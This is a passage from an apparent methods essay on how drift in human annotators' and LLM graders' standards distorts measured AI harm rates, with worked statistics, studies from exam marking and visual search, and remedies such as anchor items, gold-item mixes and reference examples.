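Rarity can also make models miss harmful text. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three models numbered lists of sentences and asked them to pick out the harmful ones. They varied the share of harmful sentences from 5% to 50%. Llama 3 found a smaller proportion of the harmful sentences when they were rare, as people do with rare targets in visual search. Picking sentences out of a long list is a search task, so the contrast with Llama's behaviour in the literature reviews fits the human pattern. However, the studies used different models and materials, so this could be a coincidence.

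*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that most model judges kept most of their safety verdicts when given additional context, even when that context was relevant. They changed their verdicts more often on text containing unusual words. This stability would protect a harm rate from order effects, but it would also make a grader less likely to change its verdict when context should change it.

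### When the grader itself changes

A model that grades one reply at a time can still define harm too broadly. If a developer tunes it to match labels that annotators produced after their category of harm had widened, it will apply that wider category to every later reply. The measured harm rate will then be consistent from month to month but too high.

Replacing the grader can shift the standard more than any drift seen in people. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve models scored the same 977 essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and the harshest model's average was 219 points below the most lenient's. On another set of essays, two trained human raters differed by no more than 1% of the scale, while the models differed by 15% to 33%. Twelve raters will naturally differ more than two, but hardly by that much. The models' severity had no connection with their ability to rank the essays,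 and developers commonly choose a judge by its ranking ability.

Safety classifiers differ in a similar way. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. If 6% of a model's replies were harmful, Llama Guard 3 would catch about 39 harmful replies in every 1,000 and ShieldGemma about 30. If their false-alarm rates were equal, a developer who switched from Llama Guard 3 to ShieldGemma would record a drop of nearly one percentage point in harmful replies, even though the model had not changed.

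## How to tell a shifted standard from a real change in content

When the share of replies that annotators flag changes from one year to the next, the model may be writing different replies, someone may have revised the policy, or the annotators' standard may have drifted. The developer can't tell which from the share alone. In the previous section's example of a widening category, annotators flagged 50% of replies at first and 24.5% a year later. The developer can learn more by having this year's annotators judge a sample of last year's replies.

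| | Last year's replies | This year's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's standard | 50% | 14.8% |
| This year's standard | 57.5% | 24.5% |

Today's annotators flag 57.5% of the old replies. Those replies haven't changed, so the 7.5-point rise comes from the standard. The same annotators flag 24.5% of this year's replies, so the content has improved by 33 points, rather than the 25.5 the developer first measured. Last year's standard would flag 14.8% of this year's replies, but the developer can't observe that figure because nobody applies that standard any more. The drift therefore adds 9.7 points on this year's replies, more than on the old ones, because more of this year's replies are harmless and a wider standard mostly adds false alarms. The measured size of the drift depends on which replies she uses.

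The effect of a policy revision is easier to isolate because the date of the change is known. When the policy is revised, annotators can label the same sample under both versions, with half of the annotators starting with the old version. The difference between the two sets of labels is the effect of the revision.

Researchers who use classifiers to estimate how common something is make similar distinctions. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) separates changes in how common a class is, changes in the features of the items, and changes in which label goes with which features. Annotator drift and policy revisions are both changes of the last kind. None of the six estimation methods tested in the paper handled simulated changes of all three kinds, so a developer has to find out what changed before choosing a statistical correction.

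### Anchor items

Anchor items are replies that annotators judge again at intervals, without feedback, so that the developer can check whether the annotators' standard has moved. The developer hides anchors among ordinary replies and chooses mostly borderline ones, because a shifted standard changes those judgments most. Suppose the severity at which an annotator flags half the replies falls from 5 to 4. The annotator will then flag about 72 more of 200 anchors at severity 4.5, but only about two more of 200 at severity 1.

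Anchors should also stay equally harmful over time. A reply that explains a software flaw becomes less dangerous once the maker fixes the flaw, and an annotator who then changes her label has noticed a real difference.

Suppose an annotator flags 60 of 200 anchors in January and 84 in June.

| | Flagged in June | Not flagged in June | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in January | 48 | 12 | 60 |
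| Not flagged in January | 36 | 104 | 140 |
| Total | 84 | 116 | 200 |

McNemar's test looks only at the 48 anchors whose label changed. If she were merely inconsistent, about 24 would have changed in each direction. The statistic is

(36 − 12)² / (36 + 12) = 576/48 = 12

If her standard had not moved, a value this large would occur about once in 2,000 tries, so this is strong evidence that it did. The share of anchors she flagged rose by 12 points (95% interval about 5 to 19). The share she flagged across the whole queue will have risen by less if most of its replies are further from the boundary than the anchors.

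Checks on agreement can miss such a shift because agreement doesn't depend on which way the labels change. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey of American schoolchildren, has current markers rescore a pool of answers from an earlier year and compares the scores, according to NCES, the US statistics agency for education. On items with two or three score levels, agreement with the old scores should be within 8 points of the agreement between markers in the earlier year (10 points on longer scales). The annotator above gave 76% of the anchors the same label both times. If two annotators had agreed on 80% of them in January, she would pass this check despite her 12-point shift.

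A small set of anchors can miss a real shift in an annotator's standard. If an annotator changed only two labels out of 80, both to "harmful", an exact McNemar's test would give p = 0.5. Even if every change went the same way, it would take six to bring p below 0.05. When 24% of labels change between rounds, as in the worked example, a developer needs about 130 anchors for an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point shift, and about 750 for a 5-point shift.

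The test also assumes that the 200 pairs of labels are independent. If ten annotators each judged 20 anchors, two whose standards shifted a lot could have produced most of the result, so the developer should check each person's changes before concluding that the whole team's standard has shifted.

### Memory and severe anchors

An annotator who remembers her January answer may repeat it, which would make the anchors understate the drift. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes one precaution. Annotators compared pairs of replies, then saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the replies in reverse order. Their ratings changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, depending on the quality rated. That consistency could come from steady judgment or good memory. The average also can't reveal drift, because it doesn't distinguish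 increases from decreases.

A developer can keep annotators from recalling their earlier answers by never showing anyone the same anchor twice. Half of the annotators judge set A in January and set B in June, and the other half do the reverse, so every anchor has labels from both months. The comparison is noisier because each anchor's January and June labels come from different people.

Severe anchors also raise the prevalence that the developer is trying to monitor. If she adds 200 severe replies to a queue of 1,000 that contains 60 harmful ones, prevalence rises from 6% to about 22%. Under range-frequency theory with equal weights, the annotator's boundary then moves from 34.7 back up to 39.0, which undoes more than a quarter of the shift she wanted to measure. If a filter has already removed the worst replies, even a handful of very severe anchors could stretch the range again and move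 the boundary from 30.6 to about 34. A few mostly borderline anchors change the queue much less. If anchors make up 2% of the queue, an annotator who reads 500 replies a day would need about 20 working days to get through 200 of them.

### How the choice of anchors can create false drift

Choosing anchors by their old labels, for example 100 replies that annotators flagged and 100 that they didn't, can make a steady standard look as if it has moved.

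If annotators flagged 100 of 1,000 old replies and then relabeled all of them by the same standard, 30 flagged replies might lose their flag and 30 others gain one, leaving the total at 100. Those changes would affect 30% of the flagged replies but only 3.3% of the 900 unflagged ones. If the developer instead had annotators relabel a sample of 100 from each group, about 30 replies would lose a flag and three would gain one. McNemar's statistic would be 27²/33, or about 22, which would look like very strong evidence that annotators had become more lenient, even though their standard hadn't changed. The imbalance arises because some borderline replies were originally flagged by chance, and the developer's sample includes a disproportionate number of them.

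Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) studied this problem for exam marking in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. They give three small examples in which the second round of marking follows the same pattern, yet a paired t-test indicates stricter marking, more lenient marking or no change, depending only on how many answers of each original score the examiners picked for re-marking. In their simulations, samples with equal numbers of answers from each score produced far too many false alarms, while samples that matched the original distribution of scores did not.

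Matching that distribution is wasteful when few old replies carried a flag. Donoghue and Sgammato recommend another method, which requires a second annotator to have labeled the replies at the same time as the first. The developer takes the replies that the first annotator flagged and compares the share that the second annotator flagged then with the share that annotators flag now. In the example, both would be about 70%, which correctly indicates no drift. In the simulations, the method raised few false alarms and usually detected real shifts. The American school survey already collects second labels, rescoring about 5% of answers in its large assessments and 25% in smaller ones. A simpler solution is to choose anchors using the policy writers' ratings before collecting the first label used in the comparison.

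A real shift on the anchors can still have a good cause, such as learning. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* points out that people who gave exactly the same labels as before could not have learned anything in between. If annotators are learning, their labels should move closer to the policy writers' rulings, and probably to one another's. In that study, agreement between annotators rose only from 0.319 to 0.327 (1 is perfect). That rise could be chance, so the changed labels are weak evidence of learning.

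### Judging old and new replies together

Anchors measure how far a standard has moved. A developer who mainly wants to know whether the content has improved can use blind re-rating, in which the same annotators judge old and new replies in the same sessions, in random order and with the dates hidden. An old reply is then as likely as a new one to follow a run of harmless replies or come at the end of a tiring day. Annotators may still have an unusually wide idea of harm, but they apply it to both old and new replies.

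Range-frequency theory gives a rough estimate of how much mixing the two years' replies helps. Suppose half of last year's replies came from the more severe half of a 0–100 scale, compared with 6% of this year's. If position on the scale and rank within the set have equal weight, annotators who judged each set in its own year would have used a boundary of 50 last year and 34.7 this year. In a mixture with equal numbers from each year, 28% of replies come from the more severe half, and annotators would apply a boundary of 41.0 to all of them.

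| Method | Old replies flagged | New replies flagged | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each set in its own year | 50% | 35% | 15 points |
| Both sets mixed together | 59% | 23% | 36 points |
| Both sets with the boundary fixed at 50 | 50% | 6% | 44 points |

The mixture recovers most of the real improvement, but it doesn't give an absolute standard. Neither 59% nor 23% is the true rate of harm under the policy, and both would change with a different mixture. If new replies made up 90% of the mixture, the boundary would be 35.8 and the measured fall would be about 31 points. Developers who repeat the exercise should therefore keep the proportions the same. They still need rulings from the policy's writers to know how many replies break the rules.

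*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* used a similar precaution. Its annotators judged sentences from 2019 and 2026 in shuffled order without knowing the source. When the researchers needed more sentences from 2026, they kept some from 2019 in the second batch to guard against prevalence-induced concept change, citing Levari and colleagues.

Even when the dates are hidden, annotators may recognise a newer model's replies by their formatting or by how the model refuses, and may then expect those replies to be safer. A developer can test whether the replies are recognisable by asking some annotators to guess which ones are new.

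There is also some evidence that annotators agree less when they label the same item further apart in time. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, annotators who labelled a tweet within a minute of one another reached a kappa of 0.98, while those who labelled it more than a day apart reached about 0.65. But the long gaps came mostly in later batches, when the annotators were under academic pressure, so the time gap may not have caused the lower agreement.

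### Statistical models of drift

With enough labels, a model can estimate drift from every reply that has a severity rating, and not only from anchors. Levari and colleagues used a mixed logistic model. Applied to harm, it is

log odds of "harmful" = (β₀ + u) + (β₁ + v) × time + β₂ × severity + β₃ × time × severity

As with the dots, β₁ shifts the response curve over time, β₂ sets its steepness and β₃ changes that steepness. The added terms, u and v, describe how one person differs from the average annotator. Someone with a high u says "harmful" more readily from the start, and someone with a high v becomes more ready to say it as time passes. At time t, the average annotator's 50% point is at

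severity = −(β₀ + β₁t) / (β₂ + β₃t)

Suppose β₀ is −7.5 and β₁ and β₂ are both 1.5, so the 50% point starts at 5. If β₃ is zero, the 50% point moves to 4 by time 1, which means the category has widened. If β₃ is −0.3, the 50% point stays at 5 and the curve flattens, which means the annotator is telling replies apart less well. A developer who looked only at β₁ would draw the same conclusion in both cases.

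The severity ratings have to come from people whose standard isn't drifting with the annotators', for example a panel that rates old and new replies in random order. The time terms also include the effects of fatigue, learning and anything else that changes over time. A developer could account for these effects by keeping a few annotators on a queue with constant prevalence, like the stable groups in the experiments.

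Examiners have a longer history of modelling drift. They often use many-facet Rasch models, which estimate the quality of an answer and the severity of its marker at the same time. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, sets out a version with a term for time. In terms of neighbouring scores, it says that

ln(P_k / P_{k−1}) = 1.7 × (θ − β_item − β_rater − β_time − d_k)

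P_k is the chance that a marker gives score k, and 1.7 is a scaling constant. θ is the student's ability, β_item is the question's difficulty, β_rater is the marker's severity, and β_time is the average severity of all markers in a given period. d_k is the extra difficulty of getting from score k − 1 to score k.

For harm ratings, θ would be how harmful the reply is, and β_item could represent the type of harm. A high β_rater describes a "severe" annotator, who needs more evidence of harm before giving a high score (a conservative criterion). When the harm category widens, β_time falls.

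This version can't show which markers drifted. Other versions, such as Myford and Wolfe's, replace β_rater and β_time with a separate value for every marker in every period. Uto's model also assumes that each marker's value changes gradually from one period to the next, and has another parameter for how much each marker tends to drift. Uto reports that this makes the estimates more accurate.

An estimated shift lets a developer convert a reply's flag rate from one standard to another. Suppose drift has raised the log odds of "harmful" by 1.5 for every reply. If 32% of annotators flagged an old reply, its log odds were −0.75. Adding 1.5 gives 0.75, so about 68% would flag it today. The developer could train a classifier on the converted rate, or subtract 1.5 from the log odds of new replies to return them to the old standard. She can't convert a single yes-or-no label this way, because the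 shift applies to the probability of a flag. She also shouldn't add 1.5 to the log odds for the whole queue, because the model applies the shift to each reply separately.

All of these models need something to link the periods. If this month's harm scores are lower than last month's, the replies may be milder, or the annotators may require more harm to give the same score. Both explanations fit the data equally well unless a shared reply or an independent rating links the two months. Uto's model assumes that all students come from the same population, which is often reasonable for an exam. If the replies in a queue are improving, that assumption could make the improvement look like annotator drift.

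*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) shows how hard it is to separate the two without such a link. Seventeen annotators rated replies from four models to 726 provocative prompts, and in a second phase 12 annotators rated replies from those models' successors. The statistical analysis of all 82,256 ratings allowed for some annotators being harsher than others. But each model appeared in only one phase, and the methods section describes no re-rating of old replies, so a shift in the whole team's standard would look like a difference between the models. Such a shift couldn't explain the whole result, because it should push all four rates of harmful replies in the same direction, and the rate rose for GPT and Claude but fell for Pixtral and Qwen. It could still have exaggerated some changes and partly hidden others.

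### What exam markers' drift suggests

Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed the marking of a 2002 Advanced Placement English exam, which American pupils take for college credit. They found that some markers became more or less accurate as they worked, and others changed how they used the scale. (This is Edward Wolfe, not the Wolfe of the visual-search experiments.) Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, examined whether drift would be easier to detect if markers scored a common set of benchmark essays, which serve much the same purpose as anchor items.

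The models detect some kinds of drift better than others. In simulations reported in Wolfe, Moulder and Myford's *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, the models identified several kinds when the effects were moderate or large, but they had a better than even chance of detecting practice or fatigue effects only when those were very large.

Drift can also be real but too small to matter. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay markers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others, but the total effect was less than one point on tests whose scores span 432 to 582 points. A scoring company has an interest in this conclusion, though the study appeared in a measurement journal. Drift probably distorts harm rates more, because when harm is rare, most of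 the items flagged as harmful are false alarms.

### When the total is right and the labels are wrong

Labels can be unreliable even when the harm rate matches the truth or stays the same from month to month. In the audit by Kotte, Zephyr's estimate that 43.0% of the tweets were hateful matched the true rate, although it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. The two kinds of error cancelled because each affected 68 of the 500 tweets.

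Kotte then prompted Zephyr to reason briefly before answering. Its miss rate for hateful tweets fell to 20.2%, and the published figures imply that its false-alarm rate also fell, to about 22%. But its estimate of the share of tweets that were hateful rose to 47.0%, so someone who checked only that figure would have rejected the better version.

Kotte recommends measuring both error rates on 50 to 100 gold items, with enough from each class. This should expose errors as large as Zephyr's. That sample is too small to track drift, because with 50 hateful tweets, a miss rate of about 30% has a margin of error of plus or minus 13 points. The audit covered only three small models on one collection of tweets, so Zephyr's error rates are weak evidence about larger models, but the cancellation is arithmetic and could happen with any annotator, human or machine.

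Opposite shifts could cancel out among anchors too. If annotators become stricter about self-harm and more lenient about crime, 24 anchors might gain a flag and 24 might lose one. McNemar's statistic would then be zero even though both standards had moved. A developer with enough anchors should therefore test each type of harm separately.

### Whether a wider category is a mistake

Perhaps people should expect more of models as the models improve, in which case a shifted standard is not always an error to correct. While a model still explains how to build bombs, few people will worry about replies that are merely careless with someone in distress. Once the worst replies are gone, those lesser harms deserve attention, and annotators who start to flag them may be catching problems that the written policy does not yet cover. Levari and colleagues take no position on whether it is good or bad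 that concepts such as aggression and prejudice have widened.

Rising expectations are a good reason to revise a policy but a poor reason to accept drift, because prevalence-induced concept change depends on how common harmful replies are, regardless of the merits of the borderline ones. It also works in reverse, so annotators might become more tolerant just as a model got worse.

Whether widening the concept of harm is an error depends on what the developer has asked people to do. A committee deciding what the policy should say may compare today's replies with one another, but an annotator applying the existing policy may not. If she thinks the policy allows something harmful, she can report that separately and still label the reply under the current rules. Many such reports about the same kind of reply would be a reason to revise the policy.

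The decision to adopt a stricter standard should therefore be recorded with its date and reason. The American school survey is a useful model. Its staff document any change to the scoring materials in a history of each question and review that history before the next round of scoring. NCES gives no figures for consistency with earlier years in the 2008 arts assessment because the scoring procedures had changed. A developer could similarly mark where a policy change interrupts its series of harm rates and publish one period's figures under both the old and new policies.

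Policy writers' standards can drift too, since they read many of the same replies as the annotators. A formal change to the rules might then only make official a shift that nobody had noticed. Before tightening the rules, policy writers could judge a mixed set that includes severe replies from earlier models, and check whether the replies they now want to ban still seem harmful next to the severe ones.

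## Ways to keep the standard steady

A developer has to know which way a standard has drifted before trying to correct it. Most remedies push people towards "yes" or "no", and researchers designed nearly all of them to stop people from missing rare targets. They could make the labels worse if used on annotators who already call too many replies harmful. Warnings and a cash bonus didn't stop students from widening the category of blue, so a developer will probably have to change the feedback, the queue or the question.

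### Changing the mix of gold items

Many queues already contain gold items, so the mix of gold items is one of the easiest things to change. Epping and colleagues tested this on DiagnosUs, the image-labelling app that Wolfe used for skin lesions. They recruited 290 people to identify blast cells in contests where the top twelve won between $1 and $30. A third of the images were gold items. People saw the right answer after judging each gold item, and only these items counted towards their rank. The other images represented a customer's unlabelled data, and people got no feedback on them.

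Blast cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images in every condition, but either 20% or 50% of the gold items, depending on the condition. Some participants answered yes or no, while others used a slider to give the probability that a cell was a blast. A scoring rule rewarded slider users for reporting what they believed. Each of the four conditions had 67 to 75 participants.

When 20% of the gold items were blasts, people missed 35% to 40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the normal cells, whether or not they used the slider. When half of the gold items were blasts, people missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. Epping and colleagues randomly assigned the app's users to conditions, so the mix of gold items is the likely cause. But the balanced gold set changed both which errors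 people heard about and the share of blasts among all the images they saw, which rose from 20% to 30%. Either change could have made them readier to say "blast".

In Wolfe's skin-lesion study, feedback at 20% and 50% prevalence moved people's standard in opposite directions. *How one block of trials influences the next* points out that some prevalence between the two should therefore leave the standard where it was. A team that only wants to prevent drift could use that level, but would have to find it by trial for its own task.

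Epping and colleagues were trying to reduce misses. Annotators whose category of harm has widened make the opposite error, calling harmless replies harmful. If their employer switched from gold items with the same share of harmful replies as the queue to a set that was half harmful, they would probably call even more replies harmful.

The outcome is harder to predict for annotators who previously had no feedback. An annotator with the wider standard from the earlier example would flag 95% of harmful replies and 20% of harmless ones. In 100 balanced gold items, she would hear about two or three misses and ten false alarms, which should make her flag fewer replies. If she adjusted until she made as many misses as false alarms, she would miss about 11% of harmful replies and flag about 11% of harmless ones, close to the original standard. If only 6% of the gold items were harmful, she would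 miss about a third of harmful replies after the same adjustment. Balanced gold items might therefore undo a widened category, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Gold items also add work. With one gold item for every two others, annotators have to make 50% more judgments, and the policy's writers first have to decide the correct label for each gold item.

### Asking for probabilities and correcting them

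A yes-or-no answer doesn't record how sure a person is. Suppose five of nine workers put the chance that a cell is a blast at 40%, and the other four put it at 90%. A yes-or-no vote would go five to four against, but their probabilities average 62%, so averaging would label the cell a blast. Epping and colleagues found that when 20% of gold items were blasts, averaging nine probabilities produced far fewer misses than counting nine yes-or-no answers, even though individuals missed about as many blasts either way.

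A developer can also correct probabilities that are consistently too low or too high. Epping and colleagues used a linear-in-log-odds recalibration:

ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

p is the original probability and f(p) is the corrected one. A positive β raises every probability and a negative β lowers it. An α above 1 makes the answers more extreme, and one below 1 makes them less extreme. Epping and colleagues estimated α and β from the gold items, whose answers they knew, and then applied the formula to the unlabelled images.

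For example, suppose α = 3 and β = 2.8. A probability of 0.36 has log odds of −0.575. Multiplying by 3 and adding 2.8 gives 1.07, which is a probability of about 0.75. A probability of 0.10 drops to about 0.02. These values suit one set of labels that Epping and colleagues plotted, in which about three-quarters of the images with an average probability between 0.29 and 0.43 were really blasts, and none of the images averaging around 0.10 were.

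They corrected each person's probabilities, averaged the results across nine people, and then corrected the average. The table shows the results when 20% of the gold items were blasts.

| Labels | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes or no | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, corrected individually | 58% | About 3% |
| Nine people, yes or no | 28% | Less than 3% |
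| Nine people, corrected individually | About 55% | Less than 3% |
| Nine people, corrected individually and as a group | About 9% | About 3% |

Correcting individuals made the misses worse. This can happen because someone who finds the task hard and rarely sees a blast should seldom be more than 50% sure of one. Nine people leaning the same way are stronger evidence than one, so the average of their cautious answers is too cautious. The group correction accounts for this. Epping and colleagues add that individual corrections can be unstable when each person has judged a modest number of gold items.

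They also trained image-recognition networks on each set of labels and tested them on new images. When 20% of the gold items were blasts, networks trained on the group-corrected labels missed the fewest blasts, and networks trained on uncorrected probabilities missed fewer than those trained on yes-or-no answers. Networks trained on the group-corrected labels also gave the most accurate probabilities. But every network's probabilities were less accurate than the labels it was trained on, so a developer who relies on a classifier's confidence would have to recalibrate the classifier as well.

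This correction can move labels in either direction. If annotators have widened their category, their probabilities of harm will be too high and the gold items should yield a negative β, as in the earlier example, which subtracted 1.5 from the log odds. For harm, however, the corrected labels can only be as good as the policy writers' rulings on the gold items.

The estimate also needs correcting if harm is more common in the gold set than in the queue. If half of the gold items are harmful but only 5% of the queue is, a formula fitted to the gold items will overstate the chance of harm in the queue. The developer should then subtract a further ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, from the log odds, which lowers an estimate of 50% to 5%. This assumes that the harmful gold items resemble the harmful replies in the queue, and likewise for the harmless ones.

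### Bursts of common targets

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare weapons in simulated baggage X-rays, and only one worked. In that one, people searched 1,000 bags without feedback, 2% of which contained a weapon. Ten times during this search, they switched to a block of 40 extra bags, where half the bags contained a weapon and people received feedback. With these blocks, people missed weapons no more often at 2% prevalence than at 50%.

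The searchers didn't get better at telling weapons from other objects. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) points out that false alarms rose along with hits and that sensitivity stayed the same. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar change in 125 new screeners, who found more threats after a burst at 50% prevalence but were also more willing to report a threat.

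The added false alarms could be a serious drawback when harm is rare. Suppose 60 of 1,000 replies are harmful and a burst moves annotators from the narrower standard in the earlier example back to the original one. Misses would fall from 24 to 6, but false alarms would rise from 9 to 94. A developer screening for suicide risk might accept that, but one measuring a harm rate probably shouldn't. If annotators' category has already widened, a burst would probably widen it further. Bursts on the scale of the 2007 experiment would also add 40% to the work.

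Attempts to make people search more carefully have done worse. According to Peltier and Becker, Wolfe and colleagues gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too quickly, which slowed them down without making them more accurate. A minimum reading time might likewise slow annotators down without improving their labels. Peltier and Becker tried marking the parts of a picture that people had already looked at. In their first experiment, people found 75.5% of the targets with the marks and 65.3% without them, but in two later experiments with other versions of the marks, people found fewer targets.

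### Misleading feedback

False reports of errors can shift people's standard too. In *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012), Schwark and colleagues told people that they had missed a target on 20% of the displays without one. These people missed fewer real targets and raised more false alarms. They also gained and lost points for their answers, so the false feedback may not have been the only cause.

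In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar and colleagues tested feedback without awarding points. Sixty people searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which showed a cancer. After each block, the experimenters told some of them that most people miss 20% of cancers but that they themselves were missing about 40%. These people missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback, but raised more false alarms. Telling people that they were missing only about 16.5% made no difference.

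In a second experiment with 40 people, Kunar and colleagues exaggerated the false-alarm rate as well, hoping to reduce both kinds of error. False alarms rose anyway, and misses didn't reliably fall.

False feedback can also make people stricter. *How one block of trials influences the next* describes a memory experiment by Han and Dobbins. They told some people that their misses were correct, which made them more conservative, and told others that their false alarms were correct, which had the opposite effect. In principle, a developer could use false feedback to counter drift in either direction.

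Doing so would mean lying to annotators about how well they do their jobs. That is harder to justify at work than in a short experiment, especially if their pay or future work depends on their accuracy. In the mammogram experiment, people who were told they were doing badly also reported less effort and motivation than the others.

Telling an annotator that a correct label was wrong may also teach her the wrong rule, because she learns what the policy means partly from corrections. Someone searching for a letter T, by contrast, knows what a T looks like whatever the experimenter says. If the annotator finds out about the deception, she has reason to ignore honest corrections too. Since balanced gold items can also reduce misses, a developer has little reason to use false feedback.

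Kunar and colleagues also tested honest ways to motivate people. Reading a passage about why detecting cancer matters reduced misses in the mammogram task. Signing a pledge to search carefully reduced misses in a letter search but not in mammograms. These results need replicating because each condition had only 20 people, but an explanation of why the labels matter takes almost no effort to add.

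### Adding severe replies to the queue

If rarity causes the drift, the most direct remedy is to make harmful replies less rare. A developer can add old replies that the policy's writers have judged severe, and leave them out when calculating the harm rate. Suppose a queue of N replies has prevalence p and the developer wants prevalence q. Adding n harmful replies gives

(pN + n) / (N + n) = q

so

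n = N(q − p) / (1 − q)

Raising prevalence from 5% to 25% in a queue of 1,000 replies requires adding about 267 harmful replies (1,000 × 0.20 / 0.75). The table also shows the boundary that range-frequency theory predicts for an annotator, on the same assumptions as before (severity from 0 to 100, with equal weight on position and rank).

| Prevalence | Severe replies added | Harmful replies the annotator reads | Predicted boundary |
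|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 50 | 34.5 |
| 10% | 56 | 106 | 35.7 |
| 25% | 267 | 317 | 40.0 |
| 50% | 900 | 950 | 50.0 |

The 267 replies undo only about a third of the predicted shift, and at 57 seconds each, they take more than four hours to read. They also increase the number of harmful replies the annotator reads in an ordinary day from about 25 to about 125. If those replies describe suicide or child abuse, reading the extra ones is a serious burden to put on someone to keep the standard steady.

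Restoring the range could spare annotators most of this. On the same assumptions, a handful of replies twice as severe as the worst in the queue would move the boundary from 34.5 to 41.7, further than the 267 ordinary severe ones would. Levari's 2022 work offers some support, since a wider range reduced or removed the shift. Under both the sequential model and response monitoring, however, a handful of items should have little effect. Replies twice as severe may also not exist, although a developer whose filter has removed the worst replies could put a few back. Trying a handful first is sensible because annotators would have to read far fewer disturbing replies.

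The best recent test of adding known targets is a visual search study, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), in which 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. In the ordinary condition, 10% of 250 displays contained a T. In another condition, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and were followed by feedback, which raised prevalence to 25%. Students in that condition found more of the Ts in the original 250 displays. False alarms stayed below about 2%, probably because a T is easy to recognise once seen. Grouping the extra displays into a single block, with a T in only half of them, seemed to work about as well.

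When students had to look for both Ts and Os, the extra displays mainly helped them find whichever letter appeared more often in those displays. Similarly, if a developer adds only severe replies about fraud in order to spare annotators, those replies may not help the annotators notice a dangerous passage about self-harm.

Becker and colleagues also tried leaving out the feedback. Students still found more of the letter that appeared often in the extra displays, so seeing more targets was enough to help. The balanced gold items in the blood-cell study may have worked partly for the same reason.

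Adding severe replies without feedback has an advantage over the other remedies because it makes those replies less rare. People who have started to miss targets should then find more of them, and people who have widened a category should narrow it again. Adding feedback would introduce another influence on their judgments.

The added replies have to look like ordinary ones. Airports use a system called Threat Image Projection to insert fake threats into X-ray images. CREST, a British centre for security research, warns that the fakes may not look real enough to make screeners think threats are more common. Replies from an older model could have the same problem if annotators recognise its style. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives another reason for caution. It found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people read each image.

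### Changing the question

Under each of these remedies, the annotator still decides whether a reply is harmful. A developer could instead change the question so that her answer depends less on the other replies she has seen.

Detailed written criteria keep the standard steady by leaving annotators less to interpret. For example, a policy might replace the question "Is the guidance highly actionable?" with "Does the reply name a tool and give the steps in order?", and include an example on each side of the line. They should hold the standard where the policy's writers set it, without pushing annotators towards either answer. Such criteria are slow to write and apply, and they can miss new kinds of harm.

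The only direct evidence on whether definitions and examples help is discouraging but weak. In the shape experiment by Lyu and colleagues, people who began without feedback widened the rarer category even though they had read short definitions of the invented words and seen examples.

Another option is to ask annotators which of two replies is more harmful. As with preference labels, drift should leave the order of the two replies unchanged. Under range-frequency theory, a change in prevalence could shrink the perceived differences between replies and so make some comparisons less reliable, but it shouldn't reverse the order.

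Asking people to compare items can greatly reduce the effect of rarity in visual search. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item most similar to the target on every display, whether or not the target was there. People missed far fewer rare targets across three experiments with 125 adults in total.

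But an airport can't open every bag to check its most gun-like object. As Becker and colleagues describe, Gillies and Kosovicheva (2025) therefore asked people to pick the item most similar to the target and then say whether it was the target. The low-prevalence effect returned in the yes-or-no answers.

Ranking replies by harm also doesn't show how many of them break the rules. If annotators choose the cutoff, their standard can drift again.

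Fixed reference examples, which the students who judged dots did not have, could give annotators a steady line between permitted and prohibited replies. The policy's writers choose a reply that only just breaks the rules, and annotators judge whether each new reply is more or less harmful than that one. Suppose the reference has severity 5 and a new reply has severity 4.5. If drift makes both seem a point worse, they seem like a 6 and a 5.5, but the annotator still judges the new reply less harmful than the reference and therefore permitted.

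Comparing each reply with a single reference adds some reading, but ranking all the replies takes far more work. Comparing every pair among 1,000 replies would take 499,500 judgments. Placing them on a scale of 15 ranked references would take four judgments per reply, or 4,000 in total, if the annotator starts in the middle and halves the remaining scale each time. The developer would need separate references for each type of harm, because it is hard to say whether a recipe for a poison is worse than a cruel remark. As with anchor items, the writers would have to replace references whose harmfulness changes.

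Recent work gives only indirect evidence that these questions keep labels steady. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, neighbouring levels were still ambiguous after comparing pairs. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators gave similar ratings twice, but they weren't judging harm. Neither study made harmful items rarer to see whether the labels would shift.

An experiment could settle this by having annotators judge replies under a short policy, under a detailed one, or with a reference example beside each reply, while the share of harmful replies fell from 50% to 5%. For another group under each policy, the share would stay at 50%.

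### A procedure for one labelling team

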